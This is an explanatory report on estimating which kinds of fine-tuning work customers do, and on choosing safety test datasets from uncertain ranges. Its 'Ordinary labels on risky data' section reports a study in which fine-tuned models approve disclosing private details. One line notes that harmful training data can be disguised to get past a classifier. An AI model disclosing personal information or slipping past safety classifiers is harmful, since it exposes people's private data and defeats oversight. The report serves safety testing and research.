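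| Fixed labels on training files | Listed tasks only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every file the service accepts | Staff get totals, not text | Rare categories too high, blocked work too low |
| Clusters and summaries | Unlisted tasks too | If asked | If asked | Yes | Every file, minus small groups | No formal guarantee | Rare uses too low |
| Noisy counts | Listed tasks or broad topics | If listed | If listed | In bands | Every file, minus small groups unless the list is fixed | Formal guarantee, stronger at small epsilon | Rare topics missing, listed ones off in either direction |
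| Tuned models | Broad subject | Sometimes | Sometimes | Poor | Every model the provider hosts, including those tuned elsewhere | None of its own | Large single-subject files too high |
| Surveys | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | Anyone who answers, wherever they tune | Customers choose what to tell | Secret uses too low |
| Published stories | In detail | Rarely stated | Often | Rarely stated | A few named customers | Customers approve the text | Successful AI products too high |

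### Fine-tuning done elsewhere

A company can download an open model and fine-tune it on its own machines. No provider then has a job record, training file or tuned model to examine, so even a perfect count of one service's jobs leaves that work out.

Suppose a provider handles 60% of all fine-tuning jobs, and 10% of its jobs are medical. Those jobs make up 6% of the total. The other 40% of jobs could include no medical work at all, or nothing else. The true medical share therefore lies between 6% and 46%:

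lowest share = coverage × observed share

highest share = coverage × observed share + (1 − coverage)

The range is always as wide as the share of jobs the provider can't see, here 40 percentage points. A larger sample doesn't narrow the range, because more jobs from the same service give no information about jobs elsewhere. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives the same bound for any data with missing outcomes.

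Reporting 10% for all fine-tuning would mean assuming that the unseen jobs have the same mix as the visible ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible outside well-run experiments. It is doubtful here too, because hospitals may keep sensitive patient records in-house, which would make medical work more common elsewhere than on the provider's service.

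A weaker assumption can still narrow the range a lot. If the provider assumes that medical work elsewhere is between half and three times as common as on its own service, the medical share of unseen work is between 5% and 30%, and the overall range shrinks to 8–18%. This range is only as reliable as the evidence for the "half" and "three times" limits.

The provider could look for that evidence by asking its customers whether they also tune models elsewhere, and on what, and by asking departing customers where they are going. Another provider's totals would be better evidence because they require no assumption about the jobs they cover. If a second provider handles another 25% of all jobs, and 4% of those are medical, the range becomes 7–22%.

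Coverage is also uncertain, because nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how much fine-tuning happens on companies' own machines. If the provider knows only that it handles between 40% and 70% of all jobs, the medical share could be anywhere from 4% to 64%.

Several ranges for the same quantity can be combined by keeping only the values they all allow. For example, if a survey put the medical share of all jobs between 12% and 30%, the 8–18% range would narrow to 12–18%. If the ranges didn't overlap, at least one assumption behind them would be wrong. The narrowest range isn't always the most useful. In Manski's example, data from three doctors put a survival rate at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 50% and 60%, and both limits come from the two wider ranges. The method works only if every range uses the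 same counting unit, and most surveys count companies or people instead of jobs.

### What public models can add

Some of the fine-tuning done elsewhere is visible on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers two million models there and reports that text generation is among the most common tasks. That label applies to both a model that drafts medical letters and one that writes jokes, so it is too broad for choosing test files.

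Many models don't have a usable label. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) sorted 515,480 Hugging Face models by task, 49.2% of those it examined. If 30% of the sorted models did translation, the share among all the models could be from 15% to 66%. The paper argues that the untagged models are mostly experiments or inactive. If so, the gap matters much less when counting use rather than models. For example, if the unsorted models accounted for only 1% of downloads, the range for a task's share of downloads would be one percentage point wide.

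Public data is also skewed by language. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face, although English speakers are 18.5% of the world's population. Chinese accounts for 1.0% of the volume, while its speakers are 14.3% of the population. These datasets serve many purposes besides fine-tuning, so the figures don't measure what companies tune on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to measuring this because its annotators read the documentation of popular models and, for models derived from another model, recorded only the languages used in the later training.

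None of this reveals what companies keep private. A model that sorts one company's invoices has little reason to appear on a public website.

### Customers leaving a closing service

OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning and has already stopped accepting new customers for it. Recent jobs therefore come only from established customers, whose mix of jobs may differ from what new customers would have run.

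OpenAI recommends a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that it is retiring. Some customers will probably find that they can do their task by prompting the newer model, and stop fine-tuning. Others will fine-tune a model at another service or on their own machines. Their tasks will be the ones that still need fine-tuning, so the mix of tasks that customers used to fine-tune for at OpenAI would be a poor guide to them.

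A partial closure also widens the bounds. If a service that handled 60% of all jobs loses a third of its jobs to competitors, its coverage falls to 40%, and the range for each category's share grows from 40 to 60 percentage points.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Even within one service, a sample of files will miss some rare kinds of work. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that uses the categories appearing exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample misses.

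Suppose software has sorted 1,000 training files into categories, and 42 of the files are each the only one in their category. The Good–Turing estimate is:

share of further files of unseen kinds = number of single cases ÷ number of files

That gives 42 ÷ 1,000, or 4.2%. If you shuffle the files, the last one has a 4.2% chance of being one of the 42 single cases, which are the only files of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 999. The next file from the same pool should therefore have about the same chance of being a new kind. If the 1,000 files were a random sample of 5,000, about 168 of the remaining 4,000 would be of kinds missing from the sample.

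Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compare several ways to calculate the uncertainty. The simplest also uses the number of categories with exactly two files:

margin = 1.96 × √(single cases + 2 × double cases) ÷ number of files

With 42 single cases and 15 double cases, the margin is 1.7 percentage points, so the unseen share is probably between 2.5% and 5.9%. The formula fails when both counts are zero, because it then gives a margin of zero. When there are very few such cases, Chang and colleagues use a different formula, which gives a range of 0 to 0.37% for 1,000 files with no single cases.

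The estimate is much less stable in small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fell into six groups, three of which had only one answer, so the estimated chance of a new kind of answer was 20%. One more or one fewer single-answer group would have changed that estimate by nearly 7 percentage points. A provider with only 15 German files would have the same problem. The paper's correction moves the estimate towards 50% when single-answer groups dominate, but in this example it only raised the estimate from 20% to 20.4%, against an assumed true value of 21%.

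*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that even with more data, no method can reliably estimate the unseen share for every possible distribution, at least if the error must be small relative to the share itself.

The estimate also depends on how finely the software divides the files. If every file had its own category, the estimate would be 100%. With a short fixed list, almost no file would be the only one in its category, because unusual files would all go under "other". The provider therefore needs open-ended categories and should describe them alongside the estimate.

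It should also count customers instead of files. If one customer uploads two files about a subject no other customer works on, that subject no longer looks like a single case. Choosing one file at random from each customer avoids this.

### Single cases that are mistakes

Classifier errors can push the estimate the other way. If software misdescribes an ordinary file, the file may end up alone in a category that doesn't exist.

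Biologists have the same problem when they identify microbes from DNA, because a reading error can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, note that single cases can exceed 60% of the species in a sample as a result. They estimate the true number of single cases from the species that appear two, three and four times, which are less likely to be errors. For a large sample, their derivation gives approximately:

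true single cases = 4 × doubles² ÷ (3 × triples) − doubles × triples ÷ (2 × quadruples)

If 15 categories have two files, eight have three and five have four, the estimated number of categories with one file is 37.5 − 12, or about 26. The provider had counted 42, so about 16 of those may be mistakes, and the estimated share of unseen categories falls from 4.2% to 2.6%.

This correction needs plenty of data. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, adapts it because sparse samples could produce negative numbers. Chiu and Chao also assume that the double, triple and quadruple counts are reliable. A language model that misreads a common template the same way every time would break that assumption.

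A provider could publish both figures, 4.2% and 2.6%. It could also ask the 42 customers whether the descriptions of their files are right.

### Looking for one particular use

The Good–Turing estimate covers all unseen kinds together. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results of this type don't apply to any single unseen kind. But a safety team may want to know about a particular one, such as files that train a model to give advice on poisons.

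If none of 1,000 randomly chosen files is of a given kind, that kind's true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no such file in the sample is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 1,000, so any larger share would probably have produced at least one case. In another 4,000 files, a 0.3% share would be 12 files.

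The rule assumes that the classifier recognizes every such file. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3 ÷ 800, or about 0.4%.

Unseen kinds may account for 4.2% of further files, but a kind with a share above 0.3% would probably have appeared already. The unseen files are therefore likely to be spread across more than a dozen kinds, so one extra test dataset can't represent them all.

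### Calculating before small groups disappear

The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of categories with only one customer, and minimum group sizes remove those categories from the published table. If a provider withholds every category with fewer than ten customers, a reader who applies the formula to the table will get zero. The 14-customer cut-off in the earlier example of noisy counts has much the same effect. The provider has to calculate the estimate before it removes small groups, then publish it with the table.

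Providers also withhold categories for other reasons. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic shared most categories describing misuse but withheld those describing how users got around its safeguards. A safety team relying on a published table would want to know how much the provider had left out, and why.

Publishing the number of single cases need not endanger anyone's privacy. If each customer has one file and its category doesn't depend on the other files, adding a customer changes the number by at most one. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would then give differential privacy with an epsilon of 1, and would usually move the 4.2% estimate by less than 0.3 percentage points. If the categories come from clustering, one file can move others between groups, so the clustering needs privacy protection too.

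*INSPECTRE* (Acharya, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) develops private estimates of related quantities, such as the total number of categories, and reports that privacy reduced accuracy only slightly in a variety of settings. A provider could go further and publish how many categories have one file, two files, three files and so on, without naming any of them. *Differentially private anonymized histograms* (Suresh, 2019) describes a method for this. Adding noise only to the nonzero counts would be unsafe. If no category had two files, for example, that count would always be published as zero, and one more file could make it positive and reveal the change.

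Outsiders could use these counts to calculate the margin of error themselves, but they should be careful with the correction for mistaken single cases because it divides by small numbers that the noise can easily change.

### Ordinary labels on risky data

A complete and accurate census could still miss what matters for safety. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) shows that two training files can have the same task, language, format and size but very different effects on a model.

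The designers used a language model to write 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two useful answers. In one version of the data, the assistant asks before using information from elsewhere, such as emails or old files, while in the other it doesn't ask. For example, a user wants a reminder of a past appointment. Both answers give the doctor's name and the time, but one adds that the assistant noticed a discussion of back pain and found articles about it. The designers treated this as acceptable for a personal assistant, so the data contained no explicit privacy violations.

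Goel and colleagues trained six models on each version, then tested them on 493 unrelated situations. In one, a bank manager asks an assistant to send a child some facts about saving, and the manager's notes contain a customer's balance. The model must decide whether sharing such information is acceptable.

| Model | Correct before fine-tuning | After training to use information without asking | After training to ask first |
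|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 12% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 40% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 25% | 62% |

A census would probably label both versions "office assistance, English, short conversations, 3,000 examples", but GPT-4.1 scored 6% after training on one and 91% after training on the other.

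The contrast is less clear for some models. The paper describes the loss from the ask-first data as under 1.5%, but its results include falls of 10 to 16 points for three of the six models. The test also uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2% means the model approved almost every disclosure, which may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. On a second test, where models wrote messages using stored personal details, the average fall was much smaller, at 15% of the original score.

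Public datasets had weaker effects. GPT-4o mini lost 24% of its original score after training on conversations about emotional experiences and 17% after training on customer-support messages. School mathematics problems caused almost no loss. Code with many added lines that print internal values caused a 20% loss, but the paper gives no result for the same code without those lines, so other features of the code could be responsible.

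The models trained on emotional conversations and customer support scored within 2% of their earlier results on a test of harmful requests. A safety team that measured only refusals would therefore have missed the problem, even if its training data had exactly matched the mix customers use.

A provider could add labels for features like these, such as whether the answers use personal details the user didn't mention. Goel and colleagues also scored each training example by its effect on the model's internal activity. Removing the worst 10% of the emotional conversations reduced GPT-4o mini's loss from 24% to 15%. But these labels cover only risks that researchers already know about, and people can disguise harmful training data to get past a classifier.

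### Every mix has a date

A mix describes only the period in which the provider measured it. A price cut may bring in small customers with simple tasks. A new base model may translate so well that translation customers no longer need fine-tuning. After a shutdown, the old mix may describe models that nobody can run.

Long-term averages of public dataset downloads can miss recent changes. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, English-only datasets accounted for 79.4% of all downloads from Hugging Face up to November 2025, but only 67.6% in the latest 30 days. The share for datasets that combined English with other languages rose from 11.8% to 20.1%. That month could be unusual, but a team that relied on the long-term figures would have planned too few multilingual tests for it.

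The provider can also bound how much a share has changed since its last count. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 customers trained classifiers at that count, and 200 customers have since left and 200 others have joined. If all those who left trained classifiers and none of the new ones do, 100 remain. If none of those who left did and all the new ones do, there are now 500. The share was 30% and could now be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

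Keeping each customer's label would narrow this range, but a new census is better because it doesn't require a permanent table of customers and their tasks. The provider should run one after any large change in prices, models or access, and put the dates of the files beside the results.

### When sources agree for the wrong reason

Two sources that agree may share the same bias. Suppose 5% of customers build legal products, and these customers are four times as likely as others to answer a survey. They would make up about 17% of the responses. If they were also four times as likely to appear in published stories, they would make up about 17% of those too. The two sources would seem to confirm each other, although both figures would be more than three times the true share.

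Methods that share software can also share its errors. A census with fixed labels, a clustering system and a system that reports noisy counts may all use the same language model to read the same files. If the model misclassifies veterinary notes as medical records, all three will overstate the amount of medical work.

The overlap between two sources is also commonly used to estimate how many categories both have missed. If clustering finds 60 kinds of fine-tuning, a survey finds 50, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. Together the sources have found 70, so about five seem to be missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again. It assumes that being found by one source doesn't make a kind more likely to be found by the other. If another 30 kinds of confidential work are too rare to appear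 in the published clusters and too secret for customers to report in a survey, the formula still gives 75, although the true total is at least 100.

A better check compares sources that are unlikely to contain the same errors, such as customers' answers on a job form and the classifier's labels for the same files. The answers may be wrong because a customer hid something, and the labels may be wrong because the classifier misread a file.

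### Choosing test datasets from ranges

A safety team has to use these estimates to choose datasets for its tests. Suppose it can include 40, and the provider handles 60% of all fine-tuning. If the team used only the provider's shares, medical text would get 10% of the datasets, or four. But its true share of all fine-tuning could be as high as 46%, so the tests could under-represent medical work by 36 percentage points.

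Manski discusses a rule for such decisions called minimax regret, which means choosing the option that, in its worst case, falls least short of the best one. If the team cared only about medical text, and considered too many tests as bad as too few, it would choose the middle of the range, 26%, which can't be wrong by more than 20 points. It can't choose the midpoint for every kind of work, because the midpoints would add up to more than 100%.

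A practical compromise is to split the budget according to coverage. The team chooses 60% of its datasets in proportion to the provider's mix and reserves the other 40% for work that the mix may under-represent. In this invented example, that means 24 and 16:

| Kind of training data | Share on the service | Possible share of all fine-tuning | Datasets in proportion | Reserved datasets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
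| Customer messages | 40% | 24–64% | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Code | 25% | 15–55% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Contracts | 15% | 9–49% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Medical text | 10% | 6–46% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other known kinds | 10% | 6–46% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Kinds not yet seen | 0% | 0–40% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Unseen kinds of data get more of the reserve because they probably vary widely. The team can't know what they are, but it could make sensible guesses, such as a language that public datasets neglect, like Arabic, and a file that mixes unrelated tasks. The two versions of the office-assistant data would test whether ordinary-looking examples weaken a model's handling of private information. The team should replace some of these datasets each time so that it doesn't keep testing the same guesses.

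The results should also be ranges. Suppose safeguards fail in 2% of tests on customer messages, 3% on code, 1% on contracts, 12% on medical text and 2% on other known kinds. The average failure rate, weighted by the provider's mix, is 3.1%. If the fine-tuning done elsewhere consists only of these kinds, its failure rate could be from 1% to 12%, so the overall rate is between 2.3% and 6.7%. The overall rate could be higher if the fine-tuning done elsewhere includes unseen kinds.

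Most of that range comes from not knowing how much medical work happens elsewhere. More tests on customer messages would hardly narrow it, so the team would learn more by asking hospitals and medical software companies where they tune their models.
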